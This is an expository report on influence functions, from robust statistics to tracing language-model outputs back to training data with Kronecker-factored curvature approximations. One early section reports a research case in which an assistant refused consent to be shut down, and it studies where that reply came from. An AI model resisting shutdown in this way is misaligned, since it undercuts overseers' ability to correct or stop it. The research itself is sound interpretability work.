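# Influence functions and Kronecker-factored curvature: how a tool from robust statistics and a tool from optimization came to trace language model behaviour to training data

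## The question and the mathematics needed to follow it

An influence function is the rate at which a fitted model, or one of its outputs, changes as the weight of a single data point varies. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s to find out how far one bad observation could distort an estimate. Machine-learning researchers now use it for training data attribution, the task of working out which training examples contributed to a given model behaviour. This report is mainly about large language models, which are programs with up to many billions of adjustable numbers. They learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or word fragment (a "token") and can then generate text.

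### A reply that refuses shutdown

A user told an early conversational assistant built by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, that an experiment was over and asked for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refused, saying "I do not consent to being shut down" and that it enjoyed living and learning. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made this exchange one of their test cases in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They call such a pair of prompt and completion a query, and they wanted to know where in the training text the completion came from.

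Several different processes could have produced it. The model might have copied, stitching together strings of words from its training text without regard to their meaning. It might have imitated the machines that plead for their lives in novels and articles, without any grasp of why they talk that way. Or it might have done something closer to reasoning, working out that staying switched on would serve some objective and choosing its words to that end. Grosse and colleagues thought such sophisticated planning rather implausible for the models of 2023. Reading more transcripts does not settle the matter, because the words would be the same in every case. The answer affects how fast one expects capabilities to grow and how one tries to align a model with human preferences.

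The training data offers a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* argues that if a model splices passages together, the training sequences that most influence a reply should contain near-identical thoughts, whereas sequences that share only a theme with the reply suggest that the model has learned higher-level concepts. For the shutdown query, the most influential sequences for the largest model were mostly science fiction about humanlike machines, which favours imitation. Such a list can show that a more mundane explanation than planning is sufficient, but it cannot rule out planning by itself.

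Developers build an assistant by pretraining a model on general text and then fine-tuning it, partly on human preferences. Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models, all smaller than the one behind the assistant. Their results therefore concern how a model learns to produce a refusal of this sort during pretraining, and don't explain why the finished assistant gave that reply and not another. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes attribution in general as a fundamental open problem.

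### Parameters, loss and curvature

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters. Written as one long list they form a vector,

$$\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots, \theta_D),$$

where $D$ is how many there are. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, has 1.23 billion of them, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

The loss is a score for how badly the model predicts a piece of text. For a training sequence $z$ made of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ it is

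$$L(z, \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}; \theta).$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

Training is then a search for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $N$ training sequences:

$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

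This formula is what makes the attribution question precise. Each training sequence contributes one term to the sum, so to ask what a sequence did to the model is to ask how the minimum would shift if its term were missing, or counted for more. (Real training runs stop before they reach a minimum, which causes trouble for the theory.)

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter:

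$$\nabla J = \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_D}\right).$$

Training lowers the loss by taking many small steps against its gradient. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero because the gradients of the individual sequences, which are generally not zero, cancel out. If one sequence is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel exactly, so the minimum moves.

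How far it moves depends on curvature, and curvature is what the Hessian describes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives,

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta_i \, \partial \theta_j},$$

whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ changes. It has a row and a column for every parameter, because parameters interact: the best value of one depends on the values of the others.

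Eigenvectors are the directions in which a matrix acts simply. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of $H$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if

$$Hv = \lambda v,$$

that is, if multiplication by $H$ stretches or shrinks $v$, or reverses it, and leaves it on the same line. For a Hessian the eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction.

A toy loss with two parameters shows how this works. Let $J = 2\theta_1^2 + 2\theta_1\theta_2 + 2\theta_2^2$, which has its minimum at zero. Its Hessian $H$ has rows $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. Multiplying $H$ by the direction $(1, 1)$ gives $(6, 6)$, so the eigenvalue is 6. Multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(2, -2)$, so the eigenvalue is 2. The loss therefore curves steeply when both parameters rise together and more gently when one rises as the other falls. Giving one training example a little extra weight pushes on the parameters, and a push along the shallow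 direction moves the minimum three times as far as an equal push along the steep one. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts the push into this movement by dividing the part of the push along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) describe the curvature term as the "resistance" of the other training points. One example can shift the parameters very little in directions that many other examples constrain. If no example constrains a direction, its eigenvalue is zero, so the division fails and $H$ has no inverse.

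### Training again without one example

An attribution method needs a number to represent the behaviour under study. For the shutdown query, that number, $f(\theta)$, is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. The method then scores every training example by its contribution to $f$ at the trained parameters. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) define the task this way in *Under the Influence*.

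The most direct score comes from leave-one-out retraining. Train the model on everything, train it again on everything except example $i$, and compare:

$$\Delta_i = f(\theta^\star) - f(\theta^\star_{-i}).$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the example made the completion more likely. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) calls this an idealized method. It is appealing because it carries out the counterfactual instead of estimating it, but it requires one complete training run for every example scored.

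*LoRIF* (2026), which presents a recent attribution method, includes a test that gives some idea of how much computation leave-one-out scores require. It reports these scores for GPT-2 small, a model of 124 million parameters, on a training set cut down to 1,024 sequences, only 50 of which were left out in turn. Because training involves chance and one example in a thousand has a small effect, *LoRIF* averages the results over 50 random seeds. Each seed requires one run on all 1,024 sequences and 50 runs with one sequence removed, which makes 2,550 training runs to score 50 short passages. The uncut corpus, tiny by the standards of the field, has 232,585 sequences, and scoring all of them this way would take about 11.6 million runs.

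Computing a full set of leave-one-out scores for a large model is unaffordable. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an earlier series of Anthropic models, with up to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 780 million sequences of 512 tokens, the length that Grosse and colleagues used. They put the cost of one pretraining run in the millions of dollars. Even at one million dollars per run, with no repeats to average out chance, the full set of scores would cost about 780 trillion dollars, several times the yearly output of the world economy.

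Leaving out only a few suspicious passages and retraining would require knowing which passages to suspect, which is what attribution is supposed to find out. Leave-one-out scores also have problems that a larger budget would not fix. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that these scores are highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining and prone to missing effects that belong to groups of examples. If a thousand web pages state the same fact, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so every page gets a score near zero, although together they taught the model the fact.

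### The shortcut, and why it is hard too

Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. One takes the model already trained, asks how its minimum would *begin* to move if example $i$ counted for slightly less, and extends that initial rate of change to the full removal of the example. The result is an estimate of the leave-one-out score:

$$\Delta_i \approx -\frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta^\star).$$

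The rightmost factor in the formula is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which describes how the example pushes on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters, and the gradient of $f$ shows whether the change makes the completion more or less likely. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. The formula does not require a second training run.

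Each of the two gradients is a list of $D$ numbers, which ordinary training computes routinely. The Hessian has $D^2$ entries. The table gives its size for four networks, at four bytes per entry.

| Network | Parameters ($D$) | Hessian entries ($D^2$) | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | 4,611 | 21 million | 85 megabytes |
| Small image model | 22 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 petabytes |
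| Small language model | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 4 exabytes |
| Largest model in the 2023 study | 52 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 11 zettabytes |

The smallest of these is manageable. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that a full eigendecomposition of the recurrent network's Hessian takes ten seconds. It estimates that filling in the image model's Hessian would take months on graphics processors, and it treats factorizing the result as infeasible. Rahimi (2026) writes in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* that the quintillion entries of a billion-parameter model's Hessian are more than even the largest data centers can store, multiply or invert.

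Computation is an obstacle as well as storage. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of $ND^2 + D^3$ operations. With a billion parameters, the second term alone is $10^{27}$. A machine performing $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about thirty years.

One can partly avoid this difficulty because the formula needs only the product of $H^{-1}$ with one gradient. This inverse-Hessian-vector product is a list of $D$ numbers. As *PyHessian* (2019) explains, multiplying $H$ itself by a vector takes about as much computation as one gradient, and it never requires writing the matrix down. Rahimi notes that no equally direct trick seems to exist for the inverse. Instead, one can guess the answer, multiply the guess by $H$, see how far the result is from the target, correct the guess and repeat. The number of rounds depends on how unequal the eigenvalues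 are, and in deep networks they are very unequal. Grosse and colleagues report that the standard procedure of this type often needs thousands of rounds, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient, and that it has to start afresh for every new query.

Rahimi's algorithm solves the problem exactly. The computation it requires grows only linearly with the number of layers, but with the cube of each layer's size. It therefore suits deep, narrow networks, and Rahimi concedes that modern ones are typically shallow and wide.

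What large language models required was a stand-in for the Hessian, close enough to the real curvature to give useful answers and simple enough in structure to invert cheaply. Researchers who wanted to train networks faster had already built one. The main dates are these:

- 1968–74: Frank Hampel developed the influence function within robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad.
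- 2015: James Martens and Roger Grosse published Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), a compact approximation to a network's curvature, as a way to speed up training.
- 2017: Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning to explain the predictions of individual models.
- 2018: Thomas George and colleagues published EK-FAC, a more accurate version of K-FAC.
- 2022: Juhan Bae and colleagues argued that influence estimates for deep networks approximate a quantity other than the effect of retraining, the proximal Bregman response function.
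- 2023: Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence estimates for language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

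## The influence function in robust statistics

A few bad observations can badly distort many common statistical estimates. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, gives the example of the temperatures and light intensities of 47 stars in a cluster towards the constellation Cygnus. Forty-three of the stars form one cloud of points, and the other four, which are giants, lie far from it. An ellipse computed from the sample means and covariances fits the cloud well when the giants are left out, but when they are included, neither its centre nor its shape matches the data.

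Robust statistics changes the estimate rather than removing outliers first. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) lists the difficulties with removing them: recognizing an outlier usually requires an estimate that outliers have not already distorted, several outliers together can hide one another, and wrongly rejecting observations distorts the data that remain.

### When the model is slightly wrong

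Suppose measurements scatter around an unknown centre according to the normal distribution, or bell curve. The sample mean is then the best estimate of the centre. The median, or middle value, also works, but it is only about 63% as efficient, so the median of 100 measurements is roughly as precise as the mean of 63.

That ranking depends on the measurements being normally distributed. Nagy supposes that a few of them come from a normal distribution with the same centre but three times the spread. The median becomes the better estimate once their share reaches about 10%. With five times the spread, 2.6% is enough. Estimates of spread are even more sensitive to such measurements. In the early twentieth century, Ronald Fisher and Arthur Eddington disagreed over whether to measure spread by squared or absolute deviations. Fisher's squared deviations are about 12% more efficient under an exact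 normal distribution, but they lose that advantage when 2 observations in 1,000 come from the wider distribution.

The Swiss statistician Peter Huber turned such comparisons into a theory in 1964. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's work the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures". Huber assumed that the data come from a mixture,

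$$F = (1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon H,$$

where $F_0$ is the ideal distribution, $\varepsilon$ is a small share of contamination, and $H$ may be any distribution at all. He then looked for the estimate with the best worst case over the possible $H$.

His answer is a compromise between the mean and the median. The mean is the value $T$ that minimizes the sum of squared distances $(x_i - T)^2$, and the median minimizes the sum of absolute distances $|x_i - T|$. Huber's estimator uses squared distances for observations within a cut-off $k$ of the estimate and grows only linearly beyond it. The derivative of this penalty, written $\psi$, is the pull that an observation at distance $u$ exerts on the estimate:

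$$\psi(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } |u| \le k,\\ k\,\mathrm{sign}(u) & \text{if } |u| > k. \end{cases}$$

A distant observation therefore pulls with force $k$, no matter how distant it is. The best cut-off depends on how much contamination one expects. A common choice is $k = 1.345$ standard deviations, which is best when about 5.8% of the data are bad, by the equation linking $k$ to $\varepsilon$ in *Short course on robust statistics*.

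### The estimate as a function of the distribution

In his 1968 doctoral thesis, Frank Hampel instead asked how an infinitesimal amount of contamination at one chosen point changes an estimate. His method applied to nearly any estimate.

To state the question mathematically, we treat an estimator as a functional, a rule $T$ that takes a distribution $F$ and returns a number. The median is a functional, and so is the mean for distributions where it is finite. A sample can also be treated as a distribution, with probability $1/n$ on each of its $n$ observations. $T$ gives the estimate when applied to the sample and the quantity being estimated when applied to the population.

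Now take a share $t$ of the distribution and move it to a single point $x$. Write $\Delta_x$ for the distribution that sits entirely at $x$. The influence function is the rate at which $T$ begins to change:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t}.$$

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes it as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional". (Influence curve is the older name for the same thing.)

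If $F$ has mean $\mu$, the mixture has mean $(1-t)\mu + tx$, so the mean changes by $t(x - \mu)$ and its influence function is $x - \mu$. For the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the influence function is $x$. The influence grows without bound as the bad point moves outward.

The median takes slightly more work. Let $m_t$ be the median of the mixture, and suppose that $x$ lies to the right of it. Half of the mixture lies below $m_t$, and none of the moved share does, so

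$$(1-t)\,F(m_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 0$ gives $-\tfrac12 + f(m)\,m' = 0$, where $m$ is the original median, $f(m)$ is the height of the density there, and $m'$ is the rate at which the median moves. Hence $m' = 1/(2f(m))$. The standard normal density has height 0.399 at its centre, so $m' = 1.253$. For a point to the left of the median, $m' = -1.253$. The rate depends only on which side of the median $x$ lies, so a bad measurement of 3 and one of 3 million move the median equally far.

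### The general formula

Huber's estimator, the mean and a great many others belong to one family, the M-estimators. Each is the solution $\theta$ of an equation in which the pulls of all the observations cancel:

$$\int \psi(y, \theta)\, dF(y) = 0.$$

The influence function of every smooth member follows from the same argument. After a share $t$ has moved to $x$, the solution $\theta_t$ satisfies

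$$(1-t)\int \psi(y, \theta_t)\, dF(y) + t\,\psi(x, \theta_t) = 0.$$

Differentiating at $t = 0$ produces three terms. The first is $-\int \psi(y,\theta)\,dF(y)$, which is zero because $\theta$ solved the original equation. The second is the average slope of $\psi$ multiplied by the rate at which $\theta_t$ moves, and that rate is the influence function. The third is $\psi(x,\theta)$. Rearranging gives

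$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \left(-\int \frac{\partial \psi}{\partial \theta}(y,\theta)\, dF(y)\right)^{-1} \psi(x, \theta).$$

The influence of a point is therefore its pull divided by a stiffness determined by the rest of the distribution. The shape of $\psi$ alone determines whether the influence is bounded, so a statistician can design a robust estimator by choosing $\psi$.

For example, the pull in Huber's estimator has slope 1 for points within the cut-off and slope 0 beyond it, so the stiffness is the share of the distribution within the cut-off. For the standard normal and $k = 1.345$, that share is 0.821. The influence rises as $x/0.821$, or $1.22x$, until $x$ reaches the cut-off, then stays at $1.345/0.821 = 1.64$. Moderately distant points thus have a little more influence than they have on the mean, because capping the pull of extreme observations reduces the stiffness.

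Maximum likelihood, the most widely used method of fitting a statistical model, is a special case. It chooses the parameter that makes the observed data most probable, and its $\psi$ is the score, the derivative of the log-probability:

$$s(x,\theta) = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log f_\theta(x).$$

When the data really follow the model, the stiffness equals the average squared score. This quantity is the Fisher information $I(\theta)$, and

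$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F_\theta) = I(\theta)^{-1}\, s(x, \theta).$$

For the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1, the score is $x - \theta$ and the information is 1, so the formula returns the influence function of the mean. With several parameters, the score becomes a vector of slopes and the information becomes the Fisher information matrix. (The natural gradient, a method of training neural networks, also multiplies a gradient by the inverse of this matrix.)

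A language model's loss is a negative log-probability, so its gradient is the score with the sign reversed. If the $N$ training sequences replace $F$, the stiffness becomes the Hessian $H$ of the average loss. The general formula becomes $-H^{-1}\nabla L(x,\theta)$, the core of the leave-one-out estimate in the previous section.

### What robustness costs

The influence function also determines how precise an estimate is when nothing is wrong with the data. In a large sample, the error of an estimate is approximately the average of the influences of its observations. The variance of that error, multiplied by the sample size, settles down to

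$$A(T,F) = \int \mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)^2\, dF(x),$$

the asymptotic variance. The table gives both properties for the standard normal distribution.

| Estimator | Influence of a point at $x$ | Largest influence | Asymptotic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $x$ | unbounded | 1 |
| Huber, cut-off 1.345 | $1.22x$, levelling off at ±1.64 | 1.64 | about 1.05 |
| Median | ±1.253 | 1.253 | 1.571 |

On clean normal data, the median needs 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision, while Huber's estimator needs about 5% more. But if 5.8% of the data come from some other distribution, symmetric about the same centre, the asymptotic variance of Huber's estimator can't exceed about 1.29, by the bound in *Short course on robust statistics*. The corresponding limit for the median is about 1.77, and the variance of the mean has no limit.

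The third column of the table has a name, gross-error sensitivity:

$$\gamma^*(T,F) = \sup_x |\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)|.$$

The gross-error sensitivity reduces the influence function to one number, the worst effect per unit of contamination when the amount is very small. Hampel looked for the estimator with the smallest asymptotic variance among those whose gross-error sensitivity stays below a fixed ceiling. The solution is to cut off the score at a constant. For the centre of a normal distribution, the score is a straight line, and cutting it off at both ends gives Huber's $\psi$. Huber had reached the same estimator by minimizing the worst-case variance.

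### Why a derivative is only local

An estimator with a small gross-error sensitivity can still fail when much of the data is bad. The breakdown point is the largest share of the observations that one can replace with arbitrary values while the change in the estimate stays bounded. In large samples it is 0 for the mean, because a single extreme value can move the mean any distance, and one half for the median.

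Huber's estimator also has a breakdown point of one half when the spread of the data is known. If the estimate moved far enough toward infinity, every good observation would pull it back with the maximum force $k$. Each bad observation can pull with a force of at most $k$, so the bad observations can't carry the estimate to infinity while they are in the minority.

In 1972 Huber compared these ideas to the stability of a bridge. The influence function measures the effect of an infinitesimal disturbance, and the breakdown point is the size of disturbance at which the bridge falls. *Short course on robust statistics* reproduces the comparison from a textbook by Hampel and three co-authors.

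The median shows how far the influence function's prediction can be from the actual change. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of standard normal data moves far to the right. The influence function predicts that the median shifts by $1.253\,\varepsilon$. The actual shift is $\Phi^{-1}\!\big(1/(2(1-\varepsilon))\big)$, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies.

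| Share of bad data | Shift predicted by the influence function | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.140 |
| 25% | 0.313 | 0.431 |
| 40% | 0.501 | 0.967 |
| 49% | 0.614 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 0.627 | unbounded |

The figure 1.253 comes from a derivative that depends only on what happens near zero contamination, so it would be the same if the median collapsed at 20% contamination instead of 50%.

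For the mean, the extrapolation has no error, because moving a share $t$ of standard normal data to $x$ shifts the mean by exactly $tx$, however large $t$ is. But the influence of a point at $x = 1$ is 1, compared with 1.253 for the median, so anyone who checked only that point would conclude that the mean was safer. The mean is vulnerable to points farther out, and moving one per cent of the data to 1,000 shifts it by 10.

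The same textbook gives a rule of thumb that linear extrapolation tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still seems usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are 12.5% contamination, where the prediction falls about 13% short of the worst case, and 25%, where it falls about 27% short.

### From designing estimators to diagnosing data

So far, $F$ has been an idealized distribution and $x$ an imaginary bad observation, and the purpose has been to choose an estimator before seeing any data. If $F$ is instead an observed sample of $n$ observations and $x$ is one of them, the influence function gives $n$ numbers, one for each observation, that show which observations the result depends on.

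Deleting an observation $x_i$ fits the same scheme. Mixing in a negative share $t = -1/(n-1)$ at $x_i$ reduces its weight to zero and raises each of the other weights from $1/n$ to $1/(n-1)$.

Statisticians already had a practical tool that relied on deletion. The jackknife recomputes an estimate $n$ times, leaving out a different observation each time, and uses the variation among the results to put an error bar on the estimate. Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, listed the influence curve and jackknifing side by side as heuristic tools for assessing robust estimates. In the same year Louis Jaeckel, at Bell Laboratories, made the link explicit with the infinitesimal jackknife. He replaced each deletion with an infinitesimal change of weight, which turns the $n$ recomputations into $n$ derivatives at a single fit. The estimated variance is

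$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(T) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IF}(x_i; T, \hat F_n)^2,$$

where $\hat F_n$ is the distribution of the sample. This is the asymptotic variance from above, computed on the data and divided by $n$. Jaeckel wanted the sum, but its individual terms are what a later user would want for tracing a result to particular observations.

R. Dennis Cook, a statistician at the University of Minnesota, made diagnosis itself the goal in 1977. His setting was linear regression, which predicts a response from a weighted sum of explanatory variables. Cook's distance measures how far the $n$ fitted values $\hat Y$ move when one deletes observation $i$ and fits the $p$ coefficients again:

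$$D_i = \frac{\lVert \hat Y - \hat Y_{(i)} \rVert^2}{p\,\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{p\,\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{h_i\, e_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $e_i$ is the residual, the gap between the observed and fitted responses. The leverage $h_i$, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which an observation determines its own fitted value. It is high when the explanatory variables take unusual values. The right-hand side contains only quantities from the original fit, so in linear regression one can compute every leave-one-out result exactly without refitting, but no such identity exists for a neural network.

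In 1986, R. M. Loynes of the University of Sheffield said that everyone who fitted a regression model calculated Cook's distance or something close to it. Cook and Sanford Weisberg had reviewed the deletion methods in their 1982 book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, where they also described attempts to use the influence curve to give such diagnostics a firm theoretical basis.

### Cook's doubt

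Four years later, Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, granted that the influence curve had been valuable in designing robust estimators, but thought that for diagnostics it might be "more of a hindrance than a help". He objected to how many choices it required. An analyst has to construct the curve, pick one of its many sample versions, and then pick a norm, a rule that reduces the changes in several coefficients to a single number. Cook wrote that even in ordinary regression this process seemed to obscure the problem.

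Sample versions of the influence function can differ greatly. One takes the derivative of the estimate with respect to an observation's weight, evaluated at full weight, and another deletes the observation. In linear regression both give coefficient changes in the same direction, but the change from deletion is larger by a factor of $1/(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the observation's leverage. This factor is 1.01 at a leverage of 0.01 and 20 at a leverage of 0.95.

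Cook also objected to deletion because it treats an observation as either perfectly good or worthless, when the realistic worry is often that the observation is somewhat less reliable than the model assumes. He compared two observations with identical Cook's distances. Case A has leverage 0.95 and a small residual, and case B has leverage 0.01 and a large residual. Deleting either moves the fit by 3.5 on his scale ($pD_i$). Halving the weight instead moves the fit by 0.87 for case B and by less than 0.01 for case A. He remarked that one could assume ten times the noise variance for case A without serious consequences.

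His alternative, local influence, starts from the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted model. Let $L$ be the log-likelihood, $\hat\theta$ the usual fit, and $\hat\theta_w$ the fit after one changes the weights of the observations from 1 to some other values $w$. The likelihood displacement is

$$LD(w) = 2\big[L(\hat\theta) - L(\hat\theta_w)\big].$$

It is zero when all the weights are 1 and can't be negative, so the surface is flat at that point and its curvature is the first thing that conveys information. For a change of weights in direction $l$, a vector of length 1, the curvature is

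$$C_l = 2\,\big|\,l^\top \Delta^\top \ddot L^{-1} \Delta\, l\,\big|,$$

where the columns of $\Delta$ are the scores of the individual observations and $\ddot L$ is the Hessian of $L$. In the example, case A has a curvature of about 0.02 and case B one of 6.9.

Cook considers the direction of greatest curvature, which is an eigenvector, the most important diagnostic because its large entries identify observations that are influential together. He tries it on a survey of 45 flocks of snow geese, using an observer's estimate of each flock's size to predict the count from aerial photographs. The greatest curvature was 14.37, against a benchmark of 2 for a simple random sample. The eigenvector reflected errors that grow with flock size, although the fitted model assumed that they do not.

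The printed discussion of the paper includes several objections. Loynes pointed out that the curvature depends on how one expresses the weights. Writing them as $(1+w)/2$, for example, cuts it to a quarter. Cook replied that the best direction stays the same and that the curvature can be converted between forms. Frank Critchley of the University of Warwick defended the influence curve. He argued that much the same complaints applied to Cook's own construction, which also requires choosing what to perturb and how to measure the effect. He added that the influence curve had proved tractable in principal components analysis, a method for summarizing many variables by a few. Cook agreed about multivariate analysis but still held that when inference rests on the likelihood, one should study the likelihood directly, and that the influence curve takes a "circuitous route" through the parameters.

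Anthony Atkinson of Imperial College set a practical test using simulated data with 30 good observations and 20 bad ones. On such data, the direction of greatest curvature reliably identified the bad cases when there were no more than five or six. Cook reported that the method seemed to break down with larger fractions of bad cases. The curvature is measured with every observation at full weight, so it is as local as Hampel's derivative and has the same weakness when much of the data is bad.

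Critchley was closer to right about construction, since the two approaches share most of their mathematics. The fitted parameters move by $-\ddot L^{-1}\Delta\, l$ per unit change of weight, which is the maximum-likelihood influence formula with the observed curvature in place of the Fisher information. For a single observation with score $s$, Cook's curvature is $2s^\top(-\ddot L)^{-1}s$, which is the observation's influence on its own loss up to a constant factor.

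Cook's complaint about norms also does not apply to a single model output, such as the log-probability of one completion, because influence on a single number can be measured without choosing a norm. Koh and Liang worked with such an output in deep learning. Cook's complaint about sample versions still applies there, since even in linear regression, the derivative at full weight and the effect of actually deleting the observation differ by a factor of twenty for an observation like case A.

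## The 2017 revival for explaining predictions

Machine-learning researchers made little use of influence functions before 2017. Statisticians had mostly tried them on small problems, such as one from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters, and calculating the second derivatives took too much computation for models with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang, at Stanford University, found ways to approximate the calculation and used influence functions to explain individual predictions. Their paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

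Many explanation methods treat the trained model as fixed and, for instance, alter an input slightly to see how the prediction changes. Koh and Liang wanted to explain how the training data had produced the model, so they started by asking how its predictions would change if one training example were left out.

### Deriving the formula

Start from the trained parameters $\theta^\star$, which minimize the average loss $J$, and give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The minimum moves to

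$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big\{ J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) \big\}.$$

The slope is zero at this new minimum:

$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this condition at $\varepsilon = 0$ and solving for the rate of change, as for the M-estimators in the previous section, gives

$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

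The chain rule then turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on a test example:

$$\frac{d L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in test loss is this expression multiplied by $-1/N$. Koh and Liang call the example helpful if the result is positive, meaning the loss would rise without $z$, and harmful if it is negative.

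The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction, so it has only one minimum and $H$ has an inverse. The derivation also assumes that training reached this minimum, because otherwise the slope at $\theta^\star$ is not zero. Finally, the loss must be smooth enough to have second derivatives. Large neural networks generally violate the first two assumptions, and many violate the third.

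### A case with five numbers

Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss on a data point $x$ is $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, which satisfies all the assumptions. The fitted value is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss on the point 10 is $\theta - 10 = -6$, so the fitted value moves at a rate of 6 per unit of extra weight on that point. Removing the point changes its weight by $-1/5$, so the formula predicts a shift of $-1.2$. The actual shift is $-1.5$, because the mean of the remaining four numbers is 2.5.

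The gap arises because the formula keeps the old Hessian. The point 10 contributed a fifth of the total curvature, and once it is gone, the other four points hold the estimate in place with only four fifths of the original stiffness. Dividing 1.2 by 0.8 gives 1.5. For any weight change, the exact shift is

$$\theta_\varepsilon - 4 = \frac{6\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},$$

and the influence function keeps only the numerator. With $N$ data points, the formula falls short by a fraction $1/N$ of the true shift, which is 20% here but about 0.002% for a training set of 55,000.

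Estimating the change in test loss can add a second error. With 1 as the test point, the loss is 4.5 at the fitted value and 1.125 after retraining, a fall of 3.375, but the formula predicts 3.6. The formula understates how far $\theta$ moves, but it also doesn't account for how the test loss flattens as $\theta$ approaches 1, and here the second error is larger.

Removing several examples together can make the errors larger. The point 4 has no influence because it equals the fitted value, so the predicted effect of removing both 4 and 10 is still $-1.2$. The actual shift is $-2$, because removing both points takes away two fifths of the curvature. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, analysed this problem using a Newton step, which divides the removed examples' total gradient by the curvature of the remaining data instead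 of the full dataset. A Newton step is exact for quadratic losses like the one above, but it requires a new inverse for each group removed.

Koh and colleagues also compared predictions with retraining for logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss. On each of five datasets, they tested the removal of 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The influence function usually underestimated the effects but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. This is not guaranteed, however, and they constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs.

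### Working without the Hessian

The formula contains two gradients, and the order of multiplication matters. Koh and Liang first compute

$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta^\star),$$

and the influence of any training example is then a dot product between $s_{\text{test}}$ and that example's gradient. Starting from the other end would require a separate inverse-Hessian-vector product for every training example.

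They find $s_{\text{test}}$ from Hessian-vector products, which are about as cheap as gradients. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction $v$, and Barak Pearlmutter published a method for computing it in 1994. One way to use such products is conjugate gradient, which treats the inverse as a minimization problem. Writing $v$ for the test gradient, the vector $H^{-1}v$ is the value of $u$ that minimizes

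$$\tfrac12 u^\top H u - v^\top u.$$

An exact solution takes up to $D$ rounds, although far fewer often give a good approximation. Each round goes through the whole training set.

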